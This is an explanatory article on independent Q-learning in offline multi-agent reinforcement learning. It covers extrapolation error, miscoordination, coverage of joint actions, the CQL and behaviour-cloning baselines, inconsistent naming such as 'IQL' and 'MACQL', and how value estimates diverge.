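# Independent Q-Learning on Fixed Multi-Agent Datasets and How It Fails Under Distribution Shift

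## Learning team behaviour from a fixed dataset

Independent Q-learning is a multi-agent reinforcement learning method in which each member of a team learns the value of its own actions and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Reinforcement learning trains a decision-maker, called an agent, on the rewards that follow its actions. With several agents, the rewards depend on what they all do, and much of the field consists of ways to account for that. Independent Q-learning ignores this dependence and runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on each agent's own experience. Its common abbreviation, IQL, also stands for implicit Q-learning, a different method that began in single-agent work and appears in the same literature.

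Most reinforcement learning is online, meaning that agents act, see what happens and adjust. In the offline setting, the learner has only a fixed dataset of past behaviour. Researchers use independent Q-learning there mainly as a simple baseline that more elaborate methods should beat. It takes little code to implement, but getting sensible team behaviour from it is harder because the dataset records a different team from the one that will eventually act.

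### The task and the Q-value

The usual formal model of a cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) uses it throughout. At each step the environment is in a state $s$, and each of $n$ agents simultaneously picks an action $a_i$. Together these form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the joint action. The team receives a single reward $r$, and each agent receives its own observation $o_i$, which may show only part of the state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. In a simulated battle, for instance, a unit sees only the enemies within its range, shares one score with the rest of its side, and must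 act without knowing what the other units are about to do.

One observation rarely reveals the state, so an agent generally does better to act on its history $h_i$, the sequence of its own past actions and observations. A policy maps histories to actions. Finding the best set of policies for a team in a Dec-POMDP is far harder than solving a finite, fully observed task with one decision-maker. In the worst case, the computation required grows roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the problem rather than polynomially, so practical methods all approximate.

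The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. Q-learning estimates this number from experience. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the agent computes a target $y$, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action $b$ available next:

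$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b).$$

It then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(y - Q(s,a)\big).$$

The difference in the bracket is the error, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the fraction of it that the agent corrects in each update. Suppose the current estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best next value is 5, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The target is 5.5, the error is 3.5, and the estimate rises to 2.35. For a single agent that sees the full state, repeated updates converge to the correct values, provided the agent keeps trying every action and lowers the learning rate suitably. Under partial observation, the agent uses histories in place of states.

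The target includes the algorithm's own estimate of the next state's value, so an error in that estimate spreads back to earlier states. That estimate is the maximum value over all available actions, including any the agent has never tried. In a large task, a neural network replaces the table of values and outputs a number for every action, even the untried ones.

### Values for one agent, for the team, or for both

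A team can apply this update in three ways, which differ in what each value refers to. Under independent Q-learning, agent $i$ keeps a function $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ of its own history and its own action, and updates it with the formula above. Its teammates enter only through their effect on the reward and on what the agent observes next. Amato, extending an observation that Lauer and Riedmiller made in 2000, writes out the quantity that these updates estimate:

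$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a},\mathbf{h}} \hat{P}(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{h} \mid h_i,a_i)\Big[\,r + \gamma \sum_{o_i}\hat{P}(o_i \mid \mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \max_{a_i'} Q_i(h_i',a_i')\Big].$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ collects all the agents' histories, and $\hat{P}$ is how often, in the experience, the teammates had those histories and took those actions when agent $i$ took $a_i$. The value is therefore an average over the teammates' behaviour in that experience. If the teammates keep to fixed policies, the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. If they are learning too, the average changes as their policies change, and nobody has established general conditions under which independent Q-learning converges.

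A centralised learner uses a single function $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ of all agents' histories and their joint action, so it can represent cases where one agent's action is good only in combination with another's. The drawback is size, since the maximum in the target runs over every joint action, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. The resulting policy also needs every agent's observations to act. If all agents see the full state, they do not need to communicate, because each can work out the best joint action and play its own part. Otherwise, they need fast and reliable communication.

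Value decomposition falls between independent and fully joint learning, and is the main value-based form of centralised training with decentralised execution. Training uses all agents' information to produce policies that each run on local observations. Value decomposition networks (VDN) approximate the team value by a sum, $Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)$, and train the sum against the team reward. QMIX replaces the sum with a learned monotonic mixing network, so raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. In both methods, if each agent picks the action with its highest individual value, the resulting joint action maximises the approximate team value. Five agents with five actions each therefore compare 25 values instead of 3,125. Each $Q_i$ in such a sum is a contribution to the total rather than an estimate of any agent's expected reward, so its size is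 not comparable with that of an independent learner's value.

Factoring the team value into individual values limits what it can express. Suppose two robots carry a table towards a wall with two doorways, and the reward is 1 if both steer for the same doorway and 0 if they split. A sum of individual values can't represent this reward, because the two matching combinations would have to add up to 2 and the two mismatched ones to 0, but both totals contain the same four values. A monotonic mixer also fails. If "left" has at least as high a value as "right" for the first robot, then (left, right) must be valued at least as highly as (right, right), which is wrong, and the opposite ordering fails in the same way. A centralised function can represent the reward, while an independent learner's value for each action depends on how often its partner chose each doorway.

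### Independent learners as a benchmark

Independent Q-learners were first used as a baseline. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tan (1993) simulated hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a small grid. Hunters that learned their own Q-values independently served "as a benchmark" for hunters that shared their current views, past episodes or learned policies. When one hunter could catch prey alone, sharing policies or episodes sped up learning but did not change final performance. Sharing views helped only if the views were good enough, and it hindered training when hunters could see only a very short distance.

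The methods performed differently on joint tasks, in which two hunters had to close in on the same prey. With two prey on the grid, each independent hunter learned to approach a prey directly, but the hunters sometimes chose different ones, and their performance kept fluctuating. Tan's explanation was that they "ignore each other". Hunters that could see their partner learned more slowly at first, because the extra input greatly increased the number of situations to explore, but they ended up performing much better. A few years later, Claus and Boutilier generalised this contrast in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, distinguishing learners that ignore other agents from learners that estimate the values of joint actions.

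All of these agents learned online, but independent learners are a sensible starting point on fixed data for the same reasons. Each agent can use any single-agent algorithm, and the number of values grows only in proportion to the number of agents. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (Formanek, Tilbury et al., 2024) adopted a baseline that uses no value decomposition and no global state. It adds only the conservative Q-learning (CQL) penalty to independent Q-learning, which lowers the values of actions that are rare in the dataset. If a method with a mixing network and access to the full state cannot beat this baseline, the comparison gives no evidence that these additions help.

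Independent learners also need no record of their teammates' actions. *Offline Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Lu, 2021) studies a setting in which each agent's dataset contains only its own actions, as might happen when the agents are vehicles or robots from competing companies. Even pooling the datasets would not make centralised training possible, because the companies gathered them separately and nothing links a record in one to a record in another. The agents therefore have to use some form of independent learning.

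### Three ways the data can mislead

A hospital cannot run new experiments on past patients, and a company with logs of human driving cannot deploy a possibly unsafe controller to collect better logs. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives both as reasons to learn offline, and identifies coverage as the central difficulty. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the dataset. The data contain no information about states and actions that this policy never tried, so no algorithm can reliably improve on the policy there.

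An agent that cannot try actions for itself can learn poorly even when the data look ample. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained two copies of a single-agent algorithm on the same records from a simulated hopping robot. One copy chose the actions that generated the records, and the other only learned from them. The passive copy did much worse in every trial. An online agent that overestimates an action's value will try it, receive less reward than predicted and correct the estimate, whereas a passive learner cannot test its estimates. Later offline algorithms narrowed this gap by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions or by lowering the estimated values of unfamiliar ones, and unmodified Q-learning on a fixed dataset is now mostly a cautionary example.

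Distribution shift is any difference between the situations and actions in the dataset and those that arise when the learned policies act. For a team, it has at least three forms with different causes, and the table-carrying robots can illustrate each.

The dataset may not include every action available to an agent. Suppose neither robot ever tilted the table in the recorded runs. The network still estimates the value of tilting, but there is no data on tilting to correct the estimate. Its difference from the true value is called extrapolation error, which also occurs in single-agent offline learning. Because the Q-learning target uses the highest estimated value, it favours overestimates, and these errors can compound over repeated updates until the values diverge.

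Teammates may also learn to behave differently from how they did in the dataset. Suppose the second robot usually stood idle in the records when the first one lifted. The first robot then learns a low value for lifting, which is correct for the recorded behaviour. Once the second robot has learned to lift too, that value is wrong, even though the data contains many examples of the first robot lifting. Jiang and Lu call this gap between recorded and actual consequences transition bias. More data from the same behaviour policy does not remove the bias, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

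Finally, a joint action may be missing from the dataset even though each robot's part of it is present. Suppose the dataset merges runs from two crews, one that always used the left doorway and one that always used the right. Each robot often went left and often went right, and always succeeded, but the two robots never used different doorways in the same run. Two robots that learn separately will rate both doorways equally and may choose different ones. This is called miscoordination, where each policy is sensible given the data but the policies do badly together.

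In a centralised learner, this last problem becomes extrapolation error over joint actions, because the learner must estimate a value for the missing combination (left, right) to take its maximum. An independent learner never evaluates the pair, and its values can be exact averages over the dataset even when the policies clash. A builder who checks only that the estimates look stable will therefore miss the clash.

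The three forms overlap in practice. Robots that split between the doorways have also met a partner that behaves differently from the one in the data. But the forms can occur separately. In the lifting example, the dataset may well contain the successful joint action, but too rarely to raise the average.

### How quickly joint actions run out

Simple counting shows why missing joint actions are the normal condition of a team dataset. Take five agents with five actions each, and suppose that the dataset contains 1,000 records of one particular state. If the agents chose uniformly at random, each agent's record shows each of its actions about 200 times, which is plenty for estimating an average. There are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ joint actions, however, so 1,000 records can include at most 32% of them. Repeats bring the figure down further. The expected number of distinct joint actions is

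$$3{,}125 \times \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{3{,}125}\right)^{1000}\right) \approx 856,$$

or about 27%. If each agent now settles on one action, for reasons unconnected with which combinations the dataset happens to include, the chance is about 73% that nobody has ever seen the team do what it is about to do.

The same sum for other team sizes, still with five actions each and 1,000 uniformly random records, gives the following.

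| Agents | Joint actions | Records per own action | Records per joint action | Expected share of joint actions on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 200 | 40 | 100% |
| 3 | 125 | 200 | 8 | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 625 | 200 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 200 | 0.32 | 27% |
| 6 | 15,625 | 200 | 0.064 | 6% |
| 8 | 390,625 | 200 | 0.0026 | 0.3% |

*Learning Partial Action Replacement in Offline MARL* (Jin and Montana, 2026) calls this the combinatorial coverage gap. An independent learner uses only the third column, which contains no sign of the gap.

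Uniform random play is also the most favourable assumption for coverage of joint actions. If the five agents had always copied one another, each would still have taken every action 200 times, but the dataset would contain only five of the 3,125 joint actions, or 0.16%. Data from skilled teams tends to be narrower than random play for the same reason, since coordination largely means making choices that depend on one another.

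When agents play independently and at random, a joint action missing from the dataset usually differs from a recorded one in only one agent's choice. In the five-agent example, each joint action has 20 neighbours that differ from it in this way, and the chance that the dataset contains the action itself or at least one of those neighbours is about 99.9%. *Partial Action Replacement* (Jin and Montana, 2025) builds on this by changing one agent's action at a time in the learning target and leaving the others as recorded. The algorithm learns a shared function of the joint action, so it is not independent Q-learning, but like independent Q-learning it improves one agent against the teammates' recorded behaviour.

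On a task in which agents spread out to cover landmarks, it scored 77.7 with random data, while CFCQL, an established method that changes all agents' actions at once, scored 62.2. With expert data, it scored 97.2 and CFCQL scored 112. Jin and Montana attribute the reversal to tight coordination in the expert data. If the recorded actions vary only together and within a narrow range, changing even one produces a combination outside the data, and an update that never considers joint changes cannot learn their value. The comparison covers few tasks, but it suggests that a method that changes one agent at a time can lose its advantage when the data come from a better team.

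### Test environments and dataset labels

Most of the evidence on offline team learning comes from three families of simulated tasks. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of small battles in which each unit is a separate agent with a limited view and a short list of discrete actions. Its scenario names describe the sides, so 5m_vs_6m has five marines against six. Multi-agent MuJoCo divides the joints of one simulated robot among several agents, each observing part of the body and applying continuous forces. The multi-agent particle environments are simple two-dimensional worlds in which dots cover landmarks or chase one another.

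Q-learning has to find the maximum value over all actions, which is easy when an agent chooses from a short list, as in SMAC, but harder when actions are continuous forces, as in MuJoCo. Strict independent Q-learning is therefore used mostly on SMAC. Work on MuJoCo uses independent actor-critic methods instead, which train a separate policy network alongside the value estimate.

These benchmarks are ageing. A second version of SMAC removes the original's determinism and hides more of the state, and Amato lists many newer domains. Tasks with the same name can also differ. Formanek and colleagues found that one group had altered multi-agent MuJoCo so that every agent saw everything, and that two published datasets for 5m_vs_6m came from incompatible versions of the game.

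Two sets of labels are used to describe the quality of a dataset's behaviour policy. In the first, "random" data come from untrained agents, "medium" data from partly trained agents and "expert" data from fully trained agents, while "replay" or "medium-replay" data contain the agents' experience from training. In the second, datasets are labelled poor, medium or good according to the return, which is the total reward per episode. For the SMAC scenario 2s3z in the public OG-MARL collection, the mean returns of the poor, medium and good datasets are 6.9, 12.6 and 18.3.

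Labels such as "medium" are not applied consistently across datasets. Formanek, Beyers and colleagues (2024), in *Putting Data at the Centre of Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed thirteen papers and found that most had generated their own data, that naming followed no common rule, and that only three had reported the spread of returns. To show how much datasets with the same label can differ, they took two "medium" datasets for 5m_vs_6m from different sources and trimmed them until the returns matched almost exactly, with a mean of 12.05 and a standard deviation of 4.36 in both. Independent Q-learning with the CQL penalty, run over ten random seeds, still performed very differently on the two.

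The two datasets did differ in the variety of their contents. Formanek and colleagues measure this with a score called Joint-SACo, the number of distinct pairs of state and joint action divided by the total number of pairs. One dataset scored 0.83 and the other 0.10, which means that nine in ten of the second dataset's entries repeated an earlier one. A high score does not prove good coverage, though. The 2s3z datasets score between 0.96 and 0.98, so almost no pair of state and joint action occurs twice in roughly a million records. States there have far fewer records than the thousand in the counting example, and the network has to fill in most joint actions by generalising from other states.

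## Specifying the independent baseline

Two researchers who both report "independent Q-learning with CQL" may have trained networks with different inputs and minimised different losses. Formanek and colleagues released two baselines with *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* that are useful reference points. The first, for discrete actions, is independent Q-learning with a CQL penalty. The second, for continuous actions, combines an independent actor-critic method with behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions. Each baseline uses the same settings across all scenarios of a benchmark, so others can copy them, but the written description leaves several choices unspecified.

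### One training step with discrete actions

The network takes one agent's observation and identity number, passes them through a linear layer of 64 units and a GRU (gated recurrent unit) layer of 64 units, and outputs one value for each action. The GRU carries a summary of earlier inputs from step to step, which stands in for the history $h_i$. All agents use the same network. A second copy, the target network, supplies the next-step values in the learning target. It changes less often so that the learning target does not move with every update.

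One training step goes as follows.

1. The learner draws a batch of sequences from the dataset. A recurrent network needs consecutive steps, which is why MARLlib's *Joint Q Learning Family*, a page of library documentation, tells users to store data by episode.
2. It runs both networks along each sequence, once per agent, to get a value for every action at every step.
3. For each agent it computes the target $y_i = r + \gamma \max_b \bar{Q}(h_i', b)$, where $r$ is the team reward, $\bar{Q}$ is the target network and $\gamma$ is 0.99. At the end of an episode the target is just $r$.
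4. It takes the squared difference between $y_i$ and the current value of the action that the agent took in the data.
5. It draws 10 random actions and adds the CQL penalty, which pushes their values down and the value of the recorded action up.
6. It averages over agents, steps and sequences, and changes the network by one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.0003. After every 200 such steps it copies the network into the target network.

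With the usual form of the penalty, the loss for one agent at one step is

$$\big(Q(h_i,a_i) - y_i\big)^2 + 2\Big[\log \sum_{k=1}^{10} \exp Q(h_i,\tilde{a}_i^{\,k}) - Q(h_i,a_i)\Big],$$

where $\tilde{a}_i^{\,1}, \dots, \tilde{a}_i^{\,10}$ are the random actions and 2 is the CQL weight. On SMAC the learner takes 100,000 of these steps, and so refreshes its target network 500 times. Afterwards each agent runs the network on its own observations and picks the action with the highest value.

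The log-sum-exp in the bracket is an assumption. DI-engine, another software library, computes the penalty this way, but Formanek and colleagues write only that they push some values down and others up, which could also describe a plain average over the sampled actions. The two versions can behave very differently even if both use a CQL weight of 2. Suppose nine of the sampled actions have a value of 5 and the tenth has a value of 9. The average applies 10% of the downward push to the highest-valued action, while the log-sum-exp applies 86%.

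Sampling is also optional when there are few actions. In the SMAC scenario 5m_vs_6m, each marine has 12 actions, and 10 random draws include about seven different ones on average. A learner could penalise all 12 with little extra computation, and many implementations for discrete actions do. The paper does not specify whether the learner excludes actions that the game forbids at that moment, such as firing at an enemy out of range. If it leaves them in, the maximum in the target can come from an action that the agent could not take. The paper also omits the batch size, the sequence length and the optimiser.

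An online independent learner can discard old records, which describe how teammates used to behave, as it collects new ones. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Design in Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2025), which trains independent Q-learners to design optical chips, recommends a small buffer for this reason. This procedure cannot do the same because all its records are old and there are no newer ones to replace them.

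### The version for continuous actions

The baseline for continuous actions uses deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a policy network to output an action directly and a critic network to estimate that action's value. In independent DDPG, each agent's critic evaluates only that agent's action.

The critic's update resembles the one above, except that the target policy's action replaces the maximum:

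$$y_i = r + \gamma\, \bar{Q}\big(s', \bar{\pi}(h_i')\big).$$

The critic moves $Q(s,a_i)$ towards this target. The policy then changes to raise the critic's value for its action, while a cloning term penalises the squared distance between that action and the recorded one. Finally, both target networks move 0.5% of the way towards the current networks. If a current network stayed fixed, its target network would close half the gap in about 138 updates.

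| Setting | Independent Q-learning with CQL | Independent DDPG with behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy or Q-network | Linear layer of 64, GRU of 64 | Linear layer of 64, GRU of 64 |
| Critic | None | Two linear layers of 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 for the policy, 0.001 for the critic |
| Target network | Full copy every 200 updates | Moves 0.5% per update |
| Discount | 0.99 | 0.99 |
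| Offline term | CQL weight 2, 10 sampled actions | Behaviour cloning weight 2.5 |
| Training updates | 100,000 on SMAC | 50,000 on particle tasks, 200,000 on MuJoCo |

The cloning weight of 2.5 is the easiest of these settings to get wrong. It comes from TD3+BC, a single-agent method that Fujimoto and Gu introduced in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). There, 2.5 multiplies the value term, which the method first divides by the average absolute value $\overline{|Q|}$ so that the size of the rewards does not upset the balance. The policy therefore maximises

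$$2.5\,\frac{Q(s,\pi(s))}{\overline{|Q|}} - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2.$$

Formanek and colleagues also use 2.5 but call it the "behaviour cloning weight". Someone who takes that name literally will multiply the cloning term by 2.5 instead of the value term, which makes cloning 6.25 times as strong, relative to the value term, as in the original. A weight on the cloning term would have to be 0.4 to match the original.

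Other work uses both conventions. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) puts its weight, $\alpha$, on the cloning term, so setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the cloning. *ManiSkill* (2021), a robot manipulation benchmark, keeps the original form, in which setting $\alpha$ to zero leaves only cloning. On the one task tested, every non-zero $\alpha$ did worse than pure cloning, but the benchmark's reported results use 0.02 because at zero the method would have been identical to the cloning baseline. Applying that 0.02 to the cloning term instead would produce a policy trained with almost no cloning, rather than one that mostly copies the data.

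Another difference from the single-agent original is the number of critics. TD3 keeps two and uses the lower of their estimates in the target to limit overestimation. Plain DDPG has one, and the written description of the multi-agent baseline does not mention a second. A builder should check the code for a second critic before attributing a difference in results to anything else.

### Degrees of independence

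Both baselines are independent in that no value depends on a teammate's action. Their agents are still connected in other ways during training, and each connection requires something that a real dataset might not provide.

Shared parameters are the most common connection. With five agents, a shared network learns from five times as many records as a separate one would. The identity number lets the agents behave differently, and *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that adding such an indicator allows shared networks to reach optimal policies. But sharing requires pooling all the agents' data, and a gradient step on one agent's records changes the values of all the others. Sharing can also conceal miscoordination. In the example of two robots and two equally good doorways, separately trained networks may break the tie in different ways, while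 a shared network with similar inputs will probably break it the same way for both robots. A team that coordinates under shared parameters might therefore fail once each agent trains alone.

Papers often don't state what their independent agents share, because it is set by the software they use. *The Extended PyMARL Codebase for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that PyMARL, a widely used codebase, shares all parameters by default. MARLlib's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient Family* lists the data buffer, the policy and the critic among the parts that independent DDPG agents can share. *An Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Radio Resource Management* (2025) uses a separate network for each agent in its independent version of CQL. It labels its centralised, independent and mixed versions separately, so readers can at least tell which one produced a result.

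A second connection is the critic's input. The Q-learning baseline uses only local observations, but the DDPG critic receives the full state of the environment. The policy still acts on local observations, so the agents can run separately once training ends. Training needs a record of the full state, which a simulator can supply but a fleet of vehicles probably cannot. The full state does not include the teammates' current actions, so the critic's values are still averages over their recorded actions. If a new method beats this baseline, access to the full state cannot explain the improvement, because the baseline has it too.

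The CQL term may be a third connection. Formanek and colleagues write that it samples from the joint-action space, which is odd for a learner whose values take only one agent's action. The simplest reading is that the learner draws 10 joint actions and gives each agent its own part of each. If the draws are uniform, each agent's part is also uniform, so the penalty has the same distribution as if every agent had sampled alone. The penalty also cannot single out joint actions that are missing from the data.

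The learner might instead add up the agents' values for each sampled joint action and apply the log-sum-exp to the totals. How much the log-sum-exp term pushes one agent's value would then depend on its teammates' values, making the method closer to value decomposition than its name suggests. If a plain average replaced the log-sum-exp, the two readings would differ only by scale.

Reading the code is the best way to settle such questions, but a repository link does not identify which version was used. InstaDeep's *OG-MARL*, the public repository for these baselines, keeps the code for re-running the paper's experiments on a separate branch. Someone who downloads the main branch may get a later version, so a report should give the branch and the exact commit.

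Jiang and Lu use a stricter setting, in which no agent's dataset includes its teammates' actions. Most of the Q-learning baseline still works there, because the penalty needs only random actions, which the learner generates, and the agent's own recorded action, whose value it raises. A penalty on totals would not work, because it needs the recorded joint action. If the agents belong to competing companies, they also cannot share a network. Results from the shared-parameter baseline are therefore weak evidence about this setting, even though papers describe both as independent.

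### Names that cover several algorithms

Software libraries and recent papers differ in which method they call "IQL". In BenchMARL, a multi-agent library, the Iql class is independent Q-learning. In Ray, a general machine learning framework, IQL is implicit Q-learning, which avoids evaluating unfamiliar actions by learning only from those in the dataset. The optical chip study uses the abbreviation for independent Q-learning, while *Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Score Decomposition* (2025) uses it for the implicit method.

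A paper's hyperparameters usually show whether "IQL" stands for implicit or independent Q-learning. Implicit Q-learning has an expectile or quantile coefficient, often between 0.5 and 0.9, and a temperature. Independent Q-learning has neither, and its online version normally has an exploration rate.

"IQL" can mean both independent and implicit Q-learning in the same table. Formanek and colleagues list their baseline as "iql+cql" next to a column headed "iql", which they copied from the paper that introduced CFCQL. The copied column is almost certainly implicit Q-learning, because it also has entries for continuous-action tasks, where plain Q-learning cannot search for its maximum. On one mixed-quality dataset for the scenario 2s3z, "iql+cql" wins 97% of battles and "iql" wins 19%. That gap compares two different algorithms from two groups' code, so it does not measure the effect of adding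 a penalty to independent Q-learning. Elsewhere in the same appendix, the baseline is called IDRQN+CQL, for independent deep recurrent Q-networks.

"Multi-agent CQL", usually shortened to MACQL, is an even vaguer name. Formanek and colleagues examined five papers, published between 2021 and 2023, that introduced the methods MAICQ, OMAR, MADT, CFCQL and OMIGA. Each paper reports that its new method beats a baseline with roughly this name, but the papers describe the baseline differently, and only one provides full code for it.

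| Paper that introduced | Its description of multi-agent CQL | Code for the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MAICQ | A loss function and a value decomposition structure | Single-agent version only |
| OMAR | MADDPG with CQL, adapted for discrete actions | Continuous tasks only |
| MADT | CQL with a mixing network | None |
| CFCQL | A "naive extension" of CQL, with a loss function | Complete |
| OMIGA | Value decomposition with a policy constraint | None |

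MADDPG, in the second row, is a version of DDPG whose critic takes the state and every agent's action as input. Jiang and Lu use the name MACQL in yet another sense, for a fully decentralised learner that reweights the data to allow for changing teammates.

Algorithms called multi-agent CQL can have very different published scores. On the same expert dataset for the landmark-covering task, the OMAR paper reports 98.2 for its version and the CFCQL paper reports 12.2 for its own, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is expert play. The order reverses on the random dataset, where the first scores 24.0 and the second 45.6, so neither implementation is simply worse than the other.

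Formanek and colleagues tested whether it matters which algorithm the name MACQL refers to. They took two algorithms that a paper could reasonably call MACQL and trained both on medium-quality data from three SMAC scenarios. The first added the CQL penalty to QMIX. The second added it to MADDPG, using Gumbel-softmax to let gradients pass through a discrete choice. MADDPG with CQL did better on 8m, a battle between two sides of eight marines, and QMIX with CQL did better on 5m_vs_6m. The test is small, and because the two algorithms differ in several ways, it cannot show which difference caused the reversal. But it undermines a claim of having beaten "MACQL", because a new method that scored between the two on each scenario would beat QMIX with CQL on 8m and MADDPG with CQL on 5m_vs_6m.

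Saying that CQL ran "with default settings" does not help much either, because defaults differ between libraries. Ray uses a fixed weight of 5 and trains its policy by behaviour cloning for the first 20,000 iterations. Tianshou's *cql* starts from a weight of 1 and adjusts the strength of the penalty automatically. Both are single-agent actor-critic implementations, so a team version based on either would also differ from recurrent Q-learning in ways the name CQL does not specify.

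### What a report must state

A reader should be able to rebuild the baseline from the following details.

- The full name of the algorithm, with "independent" or "implicit" written out, and the offline term added to it.
- What each network takes as input, both in training and when the agents act.
- Which parts the agents share, including parameters and data, and whether each input carries an agent identity.
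- The complete loss as a formula, showing which term each weight multiplies, how the learner samples actions for the penalty, and how it treats forbidden actions.
- The network sizes, number of critics, optimiser, learning rates, batch size, sequence length, discount, target update rule and number of updates.
- Whether the settings stayed fixed across tasks, and how the builder chose them.
- The branch and commit of the code, the version of the environment, and the source of the dataset. OG-MARL alone offers datasets for 5m_vs_6m from three different sources.

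## Detecting and stopping runaway value estimates

Without its CQL penalty, the discrete-action baseline is ordinary Q-learning on a fixed dataset. Its value estimates can grow into the thousands on a task where the best recorded return is 20, and the resulting policy is usually useless. The penalty is one of several ways to prevent this growth. They act on different parts of the process, so choosing among them requires knowing how the growth starts.

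### How an unseen action enters the target

Suppose again that neither of the two robots carrying the table ever tilted it in the recorded runs. In some state $s'$, the recorded actions are worth 4 and 5, and the network estimates both correctly. Tilting is worth 3, but the network has no data on it and outputs 7. An update on a record that leads to $s'$ goes as follows.

1. The learner computes the values of all three actions in $s'$, which are 4, 5 and 7.
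2. It takes the maximum, 7. With a discount of 0.99, the target is $0.99 \times (7-5) = 1.98$ too high.
3. It moves the value of the recorded action in the previous state towards this target.
4. The same change to the network's weights also shifts the value of tilting in $s'$, often upwards, because all the values depend on shared weights.
5. The next record that leads to $s'$ then produces an even higher target.

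Nothing in the data lowers the estimated value of tilting. If the network had output 1 instead of 7, the maximum would have come from another action and the target would have been correct. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that errors can therefore produce a persistent overestimate even when they are not positive on average.

Passing an error back through the target spreads it without enlarging it. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 2 becomes 1.98 one step earlier and 1.21 fifty steps earlier. Errors grow because the value estimates for different states and actions share weights. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a separate table entry for every state and action converges on a fixed dataset, as long as it keeps sampling every record. It converges to the optimal values for the task as the dataset describes it, and any action missing from the data keeps its initial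 value.

Neural networks behaved very differently in the same work. Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on a million transitions from an expert controller for a simulated hopping robot. The learner soon chose actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. The estimates were still unstable on a second dataset of the same size, gathered with heavy random noise to cover many actions.

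### A one-weight example

The feedback that makes value estimates run away can occur in a very simple model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which the value function has a single weight. The example is easy to adapt to action values.

Let the value of an action be $w$ times a fixed number, called its feature. The dataset contains one transition, in which an action with feature 1 earns a reward of 0. In the next state, the agent could take a recorded action with feature 1 or an unseen action with feature 2. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. If $w$ starts at 1, the two next actions have estimated values of 1 and 2, and the maximum picks the unseen one. With a discount of 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, the update is

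$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(0.99 \times 2w - w) = 1.098\,w.$$

The first target is 1.98 and the error is 0.98, so the weight rises to 1.098. This also raises the value of the unseen action to 2.196, and the next target to 2.174. The error is now 1.076, so the update has increased it instead of reducing it. If the target uses the recorded next action instead, the update becomes $w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(0.99w - w) = 0.999\,w$, and the weight shrinks slowly towards its correct value.

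| Updates | Weight, unseen action in the target | Weight, recorded action in the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.990 |
| 50 | 107 | 0.951 |
| 100 | about 11,500 | 0.905 |

Value estimates run away only when the initial error is an overestimate. If $w$ starts at −1, the next actions have values of −1 and −2, so the maximum is the recorded action's value, and the weight shrinks towards 0.

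A target network slows the growth but doesn't stop it. The baseline copies its network into the target network every 200 updates. Between copies, the target stays fixed at 1.98 times the weight at the last copy, and 200 updates are enough for the weight to reach it. The weight therefore nearly doubles from one copy to the next and grows about 900-fold over ten copies. van Hasselt and colleagues report the same behaviour in the original example.

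The example is also fragile. Adding a second learnable number to the value function made the estimates shoot up and then return to 0. A large network has many extra parameters, so it may recover too, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Self-excitation in a neural network

In the example, raising the value of the recorded action by 1 raises the value of the unseen action by 2. A network has no fixed features, but its gradients play the same role. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, call the resulting feedback self-excitation. They measure how strongly a gradient step on one input $x$ changes the output for another input $x'$ by the inner product of the two gradients:

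$$k(x,x') = \nabla_\theta Q(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta Q(x').$$

Let $x$ be a recorded state and action, and let $x^*$ be the next state with the action that has the highest estimated value there. For every $k(x,x)$ that an update adds to $Q(x)$, it adds $\gamma k(x^*,x)$ to the target. If $\gamma k(x^*,x)$ is larger than $k(x,x)$, an update that raises $Q(x)$ raises the target more, and the gap between them widens.

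A dataset has many transitions that affect one another, so a matrix replaces the single comparison. Let $u$ be the list of errors, prediction minus target, over the whole dataset. For a small learning rate $\eta$, each update changes it according to

$$u_{t+1} = (I + \eta A)\,u_t, \qquad A = \gamma\, G(X^*,X) - G(X,X).$$

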